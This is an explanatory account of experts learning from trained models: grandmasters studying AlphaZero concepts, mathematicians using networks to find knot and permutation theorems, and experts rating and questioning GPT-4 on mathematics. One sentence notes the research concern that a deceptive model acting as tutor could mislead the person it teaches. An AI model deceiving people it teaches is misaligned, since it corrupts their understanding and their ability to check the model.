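The four grandmasters have all held world championship titles. In the first phase, each chose a move for a set of chess positions. In the second, they saw the same positions with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new positions that drew on the same concepts. According to the preprint, they worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third.

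Schut and colleagues did not tell the grandmasters what the concepts were, because a verbal explanation might introduce errors and chess players are used to learning from themed puzzles. Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two grandmasters had the same set.

The preprint reports results as percentages, while the journal version gives the number of puzzles.

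| Grandmaster | Preprint, before and after | Journal, before | Journal, after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 42% | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 33% to 58% | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 25% to 42% | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 38% to 44% | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 1 |

All four improved, but by only 11 puzzles in total, from 13 correct out of 52 before the teaching to 24 out of 51 after it. Almost half of the gain came from the grandmaster who had solved nothing at first. The fourth row is slightly inconsistent because the journal version still lists a gain of 6%, which is right for 7 out of 16 but not for 7 out of 15.

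### A concept that one grandmaster learned and one that failed

One of the concepts involves provoking a weakness and exploiting it much later. In one puzzle for this concept, White has a bishop to bring into play, and the grandmaster put it on a natural, central square. AlphaZero instead moves it further along the same diagonal, where Black can chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen.

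The pawn that chased the bishop has left a weakness near Black's king, so this is not the waste of time it appears to be. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual count of nine points for six. White is still better, but would be losing if the pawn were on its old square.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later offers a pawn from in front of its own king to open the board. The grandmaster missed both ideas and afterwards called the plan useful but "not natural". This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the teaching and two of four after it.

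Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They wrote the descriptions themselves, because the method produces only weights and examples. To understand the concept better, they estimated how it relates to concepts people have already named, and found links to space (how much of the board a player controls) and to recapturing pieces.

The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, which is to prioritise space over material. Applying it means accepting fewer or weaker pieces in return for more room to move the others. This case fits Schut and colleagues' general explanation for differences between AlphaZero and human players. They suggest that people approach a position with fixed expectations about which concepts matter there, whereas AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily from one side of the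 board to the other.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the concept that the other grandmaster seemed to learn also involves giving up material, including a queen, and is linked to space. With four test puzzles per concept, the difference between success and failure could easily come from which puzzles happened to be in the test.

### How strong is the evidence?

The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept as statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores went up for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and went down for two, which means the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the printed figures. All four grandmasters improved, but this would happen one time in 16 if teaching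 had no effect and each were equally likely to improve or get worse.

A bigger problem is that the experiment had no control group. The grandmasters may have improved because they had practised on this kind of puzzle, or because they had noticed that the answers tended to be strange. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves, but argue that it affects elite players less than weaker ones because elite players search for unobvious moves all the time. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

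In the same study, student networks trained on one concept's prototypes also got better at random positions from AlphaZero's games. The networks therefore learned something general about how AlphaZero plays from these prototypes, as well as the concept, and a grandmaster could have learned only the general lesson and not the concept.

The puzzles used before and after the teaching also differed. The researchers allocated them at random, so neither set should be systematically easier, but chance differences are large with only four puzzles per concept.

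Another difficulty is that the grandmasters' answers were scored against AlphaZero's moves. AlphaZero is far stronger than any human, so its choice is usually a good standard, but one grandmaster disputed a move it chose that leads to a draw. Schut and colleagues also point out that AlphaZero trained to play the best move against a perfect opponent, while a human may choose a move because the opponent is tired or short of time. According to the preprint, a right move with the wrong reasoning counted as incorrect. This guards against lucky guesses, but it makes the score depend on how someone interpreted the grandmasters' notes.

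In some puzzles, players named AlphaZero's move and then rejected it, which Schut and colleagues describe as overthinking. A grandmaster who did this before the teaching already had the idea, and may have learned only to trust it. If grandmasters did this after the teaching, their scores understate what they learned.

The experiment could be improved without recruiting more grandmasters, who are scarce. Each grandmaster could solve puzzles for four concepts, study only two of the concepts, and then be tested on all four. Practice and a general willingness to play strange moves would improve results on all four, while learning the concepts would mainly improve results on the two studied.

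Random assignment is easier with ordinary participants. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), novice tutors responded to students' mistakes after reading guidance based on what expert tutors know, some of which a language model had put into words. The researchers randomly assigned the tutors to different versions of the guidance to compare what each contributed. But this knowledge came from human experts. It is harder to find enough people who could learn something from AlphaZero that no human knows.

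The grandmasters probably learned something from AlphaZero's lines, but it is much less certain that they learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues say that the result "should only be seen as a proof of concept" and that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

### Extending the method to other networks

Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the individual answers are private, though the puzzles are public. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies the comparison of better and worse lines to Leela Chess Zero, whose code anyone can use. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. The training encourages features that differ between the two kinds of line. The researchers released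 their code, so others can check or extend the method.

It is also unclear how widely such concepts apply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues looked only at standard chess positions. It studies a different chess network, which plays at an Elo rating of 2750 in standard chess but drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. AlphaZero's play might weaken less, but the drop shows that a network's chess knowledge can depend heavily on familiar arrangements. A player who learned from such a network might pick up the same dependence.

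### Words for a machine's concepts

Schut and colleagues taught by example partly because they had no words for what they had found. Been Kim, who worked on that study, later co-wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which argues that people need new words for machine concepts because the old ones suggest a closer match with human ideas than there is. For example, researchers once found a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new label, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

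One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can express anything. They reply that conversation would be very slow if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and that short words combine into new ones, as in "houseboat". Chess players have "fork" and "pin" for the same reason.

But chess players knew what forks had in common before the name became useful to them. Even the researchers find it hard to say what the examples of the AlphaZero concept with the queen sacrifice have in common, and naming the concept would not tell them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. They also write that the AlphaZero concepts were "successfully taught" to the grandmasters, which is a more confident claim than the one in the journal version of the study.

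*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to create such words in language models. The researchers added a word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. For one word, the training examples were requests for the kind of answer the word named, each paired with a single-sentence answer. The researchers then asked the model, a small one called Gemma, for synonyms of the new word.

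One of its suggestions was "lack", which seemed unrelated to brevity. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

They checked other descriptions in the same way, by replacing the new word with the model's own description and measuring the change in its answers. Across seven simple concepts, the longer descriptions closed an average of 83% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples, while the best single synonyms closed 39%. So the model can often describe what it has learned in words that move its answers toward the training examples. "Lack" shows that a description can pass this test and still be useless to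 a person. The teachability filter for AlphaZero's concepts has a similar weakness, because it uses a network as the student. Every concept that the grandmasters studied had passed the filter, but five of the 13 brought no improvement.

### Models that help to explain themselves

The grandmasters could look at AlphaZero's lines but could not ask why their own move was worse. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should act as the teacher. "Agentic interpretability" is a conversation in which the model infers what the person knows and uses this to help the person understand the model.

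One of their examples is a hypothetical chess tutor with AlphaZero's knowledge and a language model's ability to talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, introduce a new concept under an invented name, and set puzzles that get gradually harder. The player could ask questions at any point. This would address the grandmaster study's main limitation as teaching, which was that everyone got a fixed set of examples and an hour to study them.

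Kim and colleagues discuss objections to their proposal, including that a conversation may miss important parts of a model's behaviour and that a deceptive model could mislead the person it is supposed to teach. They therefore think methods that inspect a model's internals may be more suitable for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering a model's activations during the conversation and checking whether its explanations fit what happens.

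Evaluation would be harder than it was with the grandmasters. Each student's questions change what the tutor does next, so no two students get the same lesson, which makes it hard to repeat an experiment or isolate the effect of one explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in students where possible, while still measuring whether people get better at a task. The stand-ins would need checking against real students, since a word like "lack" can have a meaning for two language models that a person wouldn't recognize.

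## How did mathematicians use trained models to find new theorems?

A mathematician who gets an idea from a neural network can try to prove it, whereas a grandmaster who gets one from AlphaZero can only test it by playing more chess. A valid proof doesn't depend on how the network worked. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues used networks to find ideas in two areas of mathematics. Researchers at DeepMind worked with three mathematicians: Marc Lackenby and András Juhász of Oxford, who study knots, and Geordie Williamson of Sydney, who works in representation theory, the mathematics of symmetry. The project began in 2018 with a conversation between Williamson and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Becomes a Mathematical Collaborator*.

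### From a hunch to a proof

The method is for cases where a mathematician suspects that one property of an object depends on others but doesn't know how. Davies and colleagues illustrate it with polyhedra, solids with flat faces. Euler's formula gives the number of faces as the number of edges minus the number of vertices, plus 2. A cube has 12 edges and 8 vertices, so it has 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 faces. The table shows how someone who didn't know the formula could find it with their method.

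| Step | Who does it | Polyhedron example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect a relation | Mathematician | The number of faces may depend on the vertices, edges, volume and surface area |
| Generate data | Both, with specialised software | Compute all five numbers for many polyhedra |
| Train a network to predict one property from the others | Machine learning practitioner | The network predicts the number of faces far better than chance |
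| Find out which inputs matter | Machine learning practitioner | Vertices and edges matter, volume and surface area don't |
| Form a conjecture | Mathematician | Faces = edges − vertices + 2 |
| Test the conjecture and revise it | Both | Try unusual polyhedra |
| Prove it | Mathematician | Euler's formula |

The practitioner measures the network's accuracy on examples it did not train on. If the accuracy is above chance, there is probably a relation to find. Davies and colleagues point out that accuracy no better than chance doesn't rule out a relation, because the relation may be too complicated for that network to learn. A positive result also applies only to the kind of examples in the data, so a relation that holds for typical polyhedra might fail for unusual ones.

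To find out which inputs matter, the practitioner uses attribution, which estimates how much each input influenced a model's output. Davies and colleagues used a simple version based on gradients. For each input xᵢ they computed

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the network's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the average runs over all the examples. The derivative ∂L/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay the same. In the polyhedron example, a small change to the number of edges would change the predicted number of faces and therefore the loss, while a small change to the volume would do almost nothing.

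Attribution estimates how much a network's output depends on each input, whereas a linear probe only tests what information the network's activations contain. But gradients only measure the effect of small changes, and if two inputs carry the same information, the network may rely on either. A stronger check is to train a new network on only the inputs that attribution picked out and see whether it performs as well as the original.

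### Knots

A mathematical knot is like a tangled rope with its ends joined, and two knots count as the same if you can rearrange one into the other without cutting the rope. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however you rearrange the knot in this way, so two knots with different values of an invariant must be different.

One algebraic invariant is the signature, a whole number that mathematicians can calculate from how a knot crosses itself and twists. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the signature is closely related to the surfaces in four-dimensional space that have the knot as their boundary.

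Other invariants are geometric and describe the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has a hyperbolic geometry, which is curved so that lines that start out parallel spread apart. Each of these knots has only one such geometry, so any measurement made in it is an invariant. One example is the hyperbolic volume, which is the volume of the space measured in this geometry.

Knot theorists had long suspected connections between the two kinds of invariant but had proved very little about them. Quanta Magazine reports that the early models turned up many patterns between invariants, and Lackenby said he and Juhász had to weed out many that were already known or known to be false. They eventually settled on predicting the signature from the geometry. The signature suited the method because it is a single whole number that is easy to compute for large knots.

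The data came mainly from two sets of knots. One contained about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings, and the other contained about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings. A program called SnapPy computed the invariants. The network was simple, with three hidden layers of 300 units each, and treated each possible signature as a separate category.

The trained model predicted the right signature for 78% of the knots in the test set, compared with a chance level of 25%. Its wrong answers were all off by 2, the smallest possible error because a knot's signature is always even. Juhász and Lackenby had looked at many candidate patterns before this one, which usually makes a positive result less convincing, but trying many patterns can't explain a gap this large on so many knots.

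Attribution singled out three numbers, λ, a and b, which describe the surface of a thin tube around the knot. This surface is a torus, like the surface of a ring doughnut. The hyperbolic geometry gives it a flat shape, so one can cut it open and lay it out as a parallelogram. One side is the longitude, which runs along the knot, and the other is the meridian, which goes once around the tube. The length of the longitude is λ. The meridian generally isn't perpendicular to the longitude, so it takes two numbers to describe: a, how far it runs in the longitude's direction, and b, how far it runs at right angles to that. Mathematicians combine these into one complex number, μ = a + bi. A new network trained on only λ, a and b did as well as the original.

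The network didn't provide a formula connecting these three numbers to the signature. The mathematicians thought about their geometric meaning and combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λa / (a² + b²)

Re means the real part of a complex number. The slope also has a geometric meaning. A straight path that leaves the meridian at right angles crosses the torus and meets the meridian again. By then it has travelled one longitude minus some multiple of the meridian, and that multiple is the slope.

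When the team plotted the signature against the slope, the points lay close to a straight line, with the signature about half the slope. For example, if λ = 10, a = 2 and b = 1, the slope is 20/5 = 4 and the signature is probably 2. A linear model that used only the slope also reached 78%.

### The conjecture that failed

The team first conjectured that constants c₁ and c₂ exist such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

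|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

The team conjectured that a knot's signature differs from half its slope by no more than a limit set by the knot's volume. Several large data sets supported this. The team then tried to break the conjecture with about 36,000 more knots, made by closing up braids (strands that cross over each other in a repeating pattern). Some of these knots were counterexamples. Random knots had not revealed the problem because knots like these rarely turn up at random.

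The theorem they finally proved includes another geometric invariant, the injectivity radius, which roughly measures how short certain curves in the space around the knot are. It states that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

A radius of 0.5 multiplies the allowed gap by 8, and a radius of 0.1 multiplies it by 1,000. The theorem is therefore weak for knots with very short curves, though Davies and colleagues say the radius is rarely very small in practice. Their data show that the constant c must be at least 0.23392, and they think it may be at most 0.3. They also proved a version that replaces the radius with a term for the short curves themselves. The full proofs are in a companion paper, *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021).

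There are two accounts of how the injectivity radius came into the theorem. Quanta Magazine reports that Juhász and Lackenby knew from experience that something was missing. Davies and colleagues mention that attribution also ranked the radius among the next most important inputs. Both accounts may be true, and nobody can now say whether the mathematicians would have thought of the radius without the ranking.

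The theorem limits the possible values of a knot's signature but doesn't always determine it exactly, so Quanta Magazine overstates the result by calling it a "failproof formula" for computing the signature. For a knot with a slope of 4 and an allowed gap of 5, twice the signature lies between −1 and 9, so the signature could be 0, 2 or 4. The result is important because it connects two theories that had little to do with each other. Mathematicians can now use the natural slope, a geometric quantity, to learn something about surfaces in four dimensions.

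### Permutations and their graphs

Williamson's problem is about permutations, the different ways to order a list. A Bruhat graph has a point for every permutation, and an arrow connects two permutations if swapping two numbers turns one into the other. The arrow points to the more disordered one. A Bruhat interval is the part of the graph between two chosen permutations. The interval from 123 to 321 has nine arrows and contains all six permutations of three numbers, but an interval for nine numbers can have up to 362,880 points.

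Each pair of permutations that bounds an interval also has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which is important in representation theory and hard to compute. In the 1980s, George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which is that the interval's points and arrows determine the polynomial even without their labels. Intervals with interesting polynomials tend to be too large for mathematicians to develop an intuition for them by looking.

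The team trained a graph network to predict each coefficient of the polynomial from the unlabelled graph. The network keeps a list of numbers for every point, which at first records only how many arrows enter and leave that point. It then updates every point's list using the lists of its neighbours, and repeats this four times before making a prediction. The researchers modelled this design on known procedures for computing the polynomial from a labelled graph. Their main data set had 24,322 different graphs for permutations of nine numbers, and they kept a fifth of these for testing.

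Accuracy ranged from 63% to 98%, depending on the coefficient. The team then tried other ways of presenting the interval to the network, including a smaller graph suggested by earlier mathematical work. The smaller graph raised the accuracy to between 95.6% and 99%, a sign that this part of the interval might be enough to determine the polynomial.

The researchers then used attribution, keeping the points in each interval with the highest gradients, roughly the top 1%, and counting the kinds of arrow connecting them. Surprisingly, arrows that swap the smallest or largest number with another (extremal reflections) were more common than in the data as a whole, and arrows that swap neighbouring numbers, such as 4 and 5, were less common. The pattern held on average over ten retrainings, for predictions of the more complicated coefficients. The network had never received the labels that distinguish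 these arrows, so its predictions must have depended on some feature of the graph's shape that goes with them.

Williamson told Quanta Magazine that he "kind of stared at these for a few months". He came up with about ten formulas, and the DeepMind researchers checked each one against large numbers of intervals, quickly finding counterexamples to the first several. The formula that passed these checks splits an interval into two parts and computes the polynomial from them. One part is a hypercube (a square, a cube or the equivalent in more dimensions) formed by extremal arrows, and the other has the same shape as an interval for permutations of one fewer number.

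The team proved that this works for one particular way of splitting each interval. But finding that split requires knowing which arrows are extremal, which the unlabelled graph doesn't show. They therefore conjectured that any split of this kind gives the right polynomial, and computer checks confirmed this for all of the roughly 3 million intervals with up to seven numbers and for over 130,000 with eight or nine. If this is true in general, the labels are unnecessary and the combinatorial invariance conjecture is true for permutations. *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2022), by Blundell, Buesing and colleagues, gives the details.

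### Where the conjecture stands

Other mathematicians took up the idea. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) says the formula renewed interest in the conjecture and led to a proof for a class called elementary intervals. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (Zannoni, 2026) calls the approach very promising and reports that the conjecture holds for permutation intervals up to length 10, where length is the number of steps in the longest path from one end to the other. That leaves out most intervals, since the longest one for nine numbers has length 36. *Special Matchings, Brenti's Conjecture, and the Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture* (June 2026) describes the problem as "widely open".

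*Shape and class of Bruhat Intervals* (2025) suggests that the conjecture may be true for "silly reasons". Two intervals from different places very rarely have the same shape, so there may be few opportunities for identical graphs to have different polynomials. The conjecture could therefore be true even without a deep rule for deriving the polynomial from the graph. The network's results are weak evidence that such a rule exists, because it predicted polynomials for graphs outside its training data, which it could not have done by memorizing each graph's polynomial.

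In October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of manuscripts by an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One manuscript claims to prove the conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue, quotes the release's warning that some results without a computer-checked proof "could have issues". Specialists have been cautious. *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (Caselli and Marietti, 2026) leaves the proof's "eventual status" open, and *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) says only that the manuscript "claims to prove" the conjecture. Marietti is an author of both papers, so these are not independent opinions. Even a correct proof would not necessarily settle the stronger conjecture from 2021, because the polynomial could depend only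 on the graph even if some hypercube splits give the wrong answer.

### How much did machine learning contribute?

DeepMind's *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* (2021) called these the first significant mathematical discoveries made with machine learning, a judgement it attributed to the mathematicians who had reviewed the work. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disagreed within days. His *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) objects to the importance the team gave the networks. He accepts their description of what they did and doesn't dispute the value of the theorems, which he says he isn't qualified to judge.

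His case is strongest for knots. He breaks the work into eleven steps and finds that machine learning contributed to very few of them. It showed only that three geometric numbers largely predict the signature. The software that computed the invariants was probably more sophisticated than the network, and people did the rest. He also argues that deep learning was the wrong tool. It is useful for images and text, where the answer depends on very many inputs rather than a small group of them. The knot problem had millions of examples but only about a dozen inputs, three of which mattered, so he thinks conventional statistics would have been more suitable than a network with 200,000 adjustable numbers.

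The formula for the slope suggests that he is right. Since λ is a length, it is positive, so the slope is positive exactly when a is positive. The signature is about half the slope, so it should usually have the same sign as a. A simple table of correlations would probably have shown this, and would have given a knot theorist a reason to look at the meridian. The table would not have shown the role of λ and b as directly, but many standard methods can detect a nonlinear relation between three inputs and an output.

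Later re-analyses also show that the network was larger than necessary. *KAN* (2024), by Liu and colleagues, repeated the experiment with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, in which every connection is an adjustable curve that a person can plot and inspect. This network predicted the signature more accurately than an ordinary network and had far fewer adjustable numbers. *CVKAN* (2025) used a variant that handles complex numbers directly, on about 240,000 of the knots. Its best version had 6,754 adjustable numbers and reached 94.4% accuracy, while an ordinary one with 296 reached 73.9%. These are all neural networks, so they don't prove that conventional statistics would have been enough. Their designers also knew in advance that a relation existed.

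The 94.4% figure also suggests that the geometry contains more information about the signature than the original network extracted, and so perhaps more than the slope captures. However, the sets of knots may differ, so comparing this figure directly with the original 78% is not safe.

Liu and colleagues also found a small disagreement about attribution. In their network, the signature depended mostly on a, the real part of μ, whereas they read the original study as finding that it depended mostly on b, the imaginary part. The formula for the slope shows how this could happen. For a knot with a = 0 and b = 1, a small change in a alters the slope and a small change in b has no effect. For a knot with a = 1 and b = 1, the reverse is true. The ranking of a and b therefore depends on which knots are in the data and how closely each network has learned the formula. The disagreement did no harm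 because both studies kept both parts, but someone who had kept only the top-ranked input would have missed the slope.

Davis thinks much better of the work on permutations. A Bruhat interval is an enormous input, simple statistics would not have worked, and the mathematicians had not expected the extremal arrows. He still points out that the team needed deep mathematical knowledge at almost every step, from designing the network to choosing which versions of the graph to try. He would like to know how many versions they tried and how many failed. This is a reasonable request, because the network saved them far more searching if they tried a hundred versions than if they tried three.

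He concludes that deep learning is one more tool for experimental mathematics, the practice of using computers to generate examples and look for patterns. Davies and colleagues would accept part of this. They trace the practice back to the 1960s and to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem. But they claim that networks add a new ability to find patterns in data too large or complicated for people to search. That claim fits the permutations much better than the knots. They also say that their method only works if mathematicians can generate a lot of data and if the pattern shows up in examples small enough to compute.

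### Did the networks guide intuition?

Davis objects most to the phrase "guiding human intuition". He argues that people grasp an idea intuitively when it makes sense to them without step-by-step reasoning. A teacher gives students that grasp by drawing diagrams or working through examples, not by telling them that some pattern holds in a certain percentage of millions of cases, mostly because of three features. Davis says the mathematicians got nothing more than that kind of statement from the networks. In his view, deep learning mainly marked many conjectures as false and a few as worth studying.

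The mathematicians describe the work differently. Williamson told Quanta Magazine that he loves the intuitive and creative side of mathematics, and that the models were "supporting that in a way that I hadn't felt from computers before". Lackenby called the work an iterative process between the mathematicians and the machine learning experts. Davis answers that the work became famous because it involved AI, so everyone who took part has an incentive to play up the AI's role. That is a reason to discount general praise, but less of a reason to doubt specific reports, such as Williamson's account of spending months staring at the edges.

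Those reports don't support Davis's description very well either. A network that fails to predict a property doesn't show that a conjecture is false, since the relation may be too hard for it to learn. In practice, ordinary computation ruled out most of the false conjectures. The braids refuted the first knot conjecture, and checks on individual intervals refuted Williamson's early formulas. In the knot work, Lackenby and Juhász themselves discarded patterns that the models had produced. The networks mostly showed the mathematicians where to look, which is closer to Davis's statement elsewhere in his review that they gave advice about which features seemed important.

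Whether this counts as guiding intuition is partly a matter of taste. Williamson got a puzzle from the list of extremal arrows, and his understanding came from working on it himself. But he probably would not have set himself that puzzle, because he had no reason to expect those arrows to matter. For the knots, the guidance was useful, but a method needing less computation could probably have provided it.

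### How much did anyone learn about the networks?

Davies and colleagues used the networks as tools and studied their behaviour only as far as the mathematics required. They measured the knot network's accuracy and its sensitivity to each input, then retrained it on fewer inputs. They did not examine how its hidden layers compute the signature or what the 22% of knots it got wrong have in common.

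Davies and colleagues also make a claim about the network that is stronger than their evidence. Because a linear model using only the slope matched the network's 78% accuracy, they conclude that the slope captures all the information about the signature that the network had extracted. But the two models could have the same accuracy and still make mistakes on different knots, in which case the network would have been using something else as well. One could check by comparing the two models' answers knot by knot, or by training a linear probe to predict the slope from the network's activations.

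Neither check was necessary for the theorem. If attribution had picked out the wrong inputs, Juhász and Lackenby would have wasted some weeks and then failed to prove anything. McGrath and colleagues had no proof to catch such a mistake. Their claims about AlphaZero were themselves the result, so an error in a probe would have carried over into their conclusions.

Of the team's findings, the one on extremal arrows came closest to being a discovery about a model. A network that had been given only unlabelled graphs consistently relied on parts of them that mathematicians would describe using the labels. A researcher interested in the network would have wanted to know which feature of the graph it used and how it computed the polynomial from that feature. Williamson instead looked for his own formula, which may not resemble what the network does.

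## What do experts find when they question a language model themselves?

A language model replies in words, so an expert can ask it for a reason, change the question slightly and ask again. Grandmasters could not do this with AlphaZero, nor could Lackenby and Juhász with the network that predicted knot signatures. The reason a model gives may not describe what it computed, but experts can still study its replies as behaviour.

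Collins and colleagues tried two ways of having people question language models about mathematics. In an interactive evaluation, people conversed with a model and rated its responses. In a set of case studies, three experts questioned GPT-4 freely.

### Rating a conversation

To collect the ratings, the researchers built a website called CheckMate. Each volunteer picked one of six undergraduate topics, such as topology or number theory, and received a statement from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, to prove. Before starting, they rated their confidence that they could prove it alone, from 0 to 6. They could then send the model up to 20 messages, asking for anything from a definition to the whole proof. Afterwards they rated every response on two scales.

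| Rating | Correctness | Helpfulness to someone solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mathematical content | Actively harmful |
| 1 | Completely incorrect or nonsensical | Very harmful |
| 2 | Multiple critical errors | Somewhat harmful |
| 3 | At least one critical error, or multiple small ones | Unlikely to help or hurt |
| 4 | Minor errors, otherwise mostly correct | Somewhat helpful |
| 5 | One or two minor errors, almost entirely correct | Very helpful |
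| 6 | Completely correct | Definitely helpful |

Each volunteer was meant to do this with three OpenAI models (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4), on a different problem each time, and then rank the three. The site shuffled the models and hid their names, so a model's reputation couldn't affect its ratings.

The study ran for less than three weeks in April 2023 and collected 25 entries with 261 interactions, each a message and the model's response. To protect privacy, the site stored no identifying information, so the 25 entries may have come from fewer than 25 people. Collins and colleagues published the conversations and ratings as a dataset called MathConverse.

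Volunteers ranked GPT-4 first most often and never ranked it last, but its advantage depended on the topic. In linear algebra, its responses averaged 5.65 for correctness, compared with 3.11 for InstructGPT. In number theory, GPT-4 averaged 3.15 and InstructGPT 3.16. Each number theory average came from only five problems, so GPT-4's low average there could be due to chance.

Ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Collins and colleagues conclude that a useful assistant has to be mostly correct. The true connection may be weaker, because the same person gave both ratings together and may have marked a response down on both after spotting an error. Volunteers who already knew how to solve a problem also had to guess how helpful a response would be to an undergraduate new to it.

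The ratings for correctness and helpfulness sometimes differed. One GPT-4 response got 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness, because it was full of errors but had the structure of a correct proof and mentioned a theorem that the proof needs. Other responses were completely correct but not very helpful, often because they were too long. For example, someone asked how to find a particular polynomial and got a list of general steps for finding polynomials, followed by a request for more information.

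### When the rater can't check the answer

Some volunteers rated a wrong response 6 for correctness after rating their confidence at 3 or below. A 3 meant that they might be able to solve the problem, so it wasn't beyond all of them, but they were not well equipped to catch a mistake. One of these responses contained the false claim that a certain matrix had to equal its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns swapped). The paper doesn't report how often volunteers gave such ratings.

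One participant reported asking the model for a more precise error estimate while working on a problem about approximating numbers by fractions. The estimate it gave was false, but the participant realised this only when reviewing the conversation at the end. The same person admitted to often being too lazy to check long responses. Collins and colleagues suggest having outsiders rate the conversations as well.

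Experts can also miss a mistake because they know the subject well. Two of the problem statements were wrong, and the researchers left them in to see whether anyone would notice. One wrongly gave an equation only one kind of solution, overlooking the trivial case where n is 0. Experienced participants tended to correct the statements mentally from memory. When given the faulty wording, GPT-4 either pointed out the solution at 0 or stated that it was looking for non-trivial ones.

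In more than 90% of opening messages, users asked for a definition, asked a general question, pasted in the whole problem or requested a single step. People with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem. Second messages were more often corrections or requests for reasons. The models gave good definitions but responded badly to corrections. A user would point out a mistake, the model would apologise and make another, and this would continue until the user gave up. Collins and colleagues call this a frustration cycle, and a benchmark that scores only the first response would not have detected it.

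### Hart on algebra

William Hart, a number theorist, questioned GPT-4 about some of the same ProofWiki problems. One was to show that

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + 4√…)))

GPT-4 could not do it, so Hart suggested starting from the answer, 3, and working inwards to look for a pattern. Squaring both sides gives 9 = 1 + 2 × (the next root), so the next root is 4. Squaring again gives 16 = 1 + 3 × (the root after that), so that root is 5. The key to the problem is that the roots go 3, 4, 5, 6 and so on.

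GPT-4 followed the suggestion but used 1 as the first multiplier instead of 2. It got 8, then 31.5, then about 330.4, and reported that there was no simple pattern. When Hart told it its relations were wrong, it wrote new ones with the multipliers in reverse order and again stopped without a solution.

Hart concluded that GPT-4's obstacle was often "high school algebra rather than the depth of the mathematics". The published conversation supports this, although GPT-4's arithmetic in it is better than his summary suggests. He describes hopeless numerical errors in every attempt, but in this conversation each number follows correctly from a wrong starting point.

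Another problem was to show that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no whole-number solutions when n and m are greater than 1. GPT-4 expanded aⁿ in a way that would let it use remainders after division by 4, which Hart thought showed some planning. It then treated its expansion of aⁿ as if it were an expansion of 1 + aⁿ. Hart asked it to solve the problem many more times. Each time the strategy was good but the algebra went wrong in a different place, which a benchmark would have recorded only as a series of failures.

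Hart also used follow-up questions to test steps that GPT-4 had given without proof. One proof used a sequence of fractions that approach an irrational number, and it relied on some denominator being more than √5 (about 2.24) times the one before. Hart asked why this must happen. GPT-4's answer was that otherwise the denominators would stay below an exponential curve, which would contradict the fact that they grow at least linearly. The two don't contradict each other, since many sequences do both. The claim about the denominators is also false. For the golden ratio, they are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and none is more than double the one before.

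### Gowers on examples

The mathematician and Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers wanted to know whether GPT-4 was reasoning or reproducing text it had seen. A correct answer to a familiar problem could come from either, so he asked for mathematical objects with unusual combinations of properties, which were unlikely to appear in the training text. He also chose questions that he could make gradually harder until GPT-4 failed.

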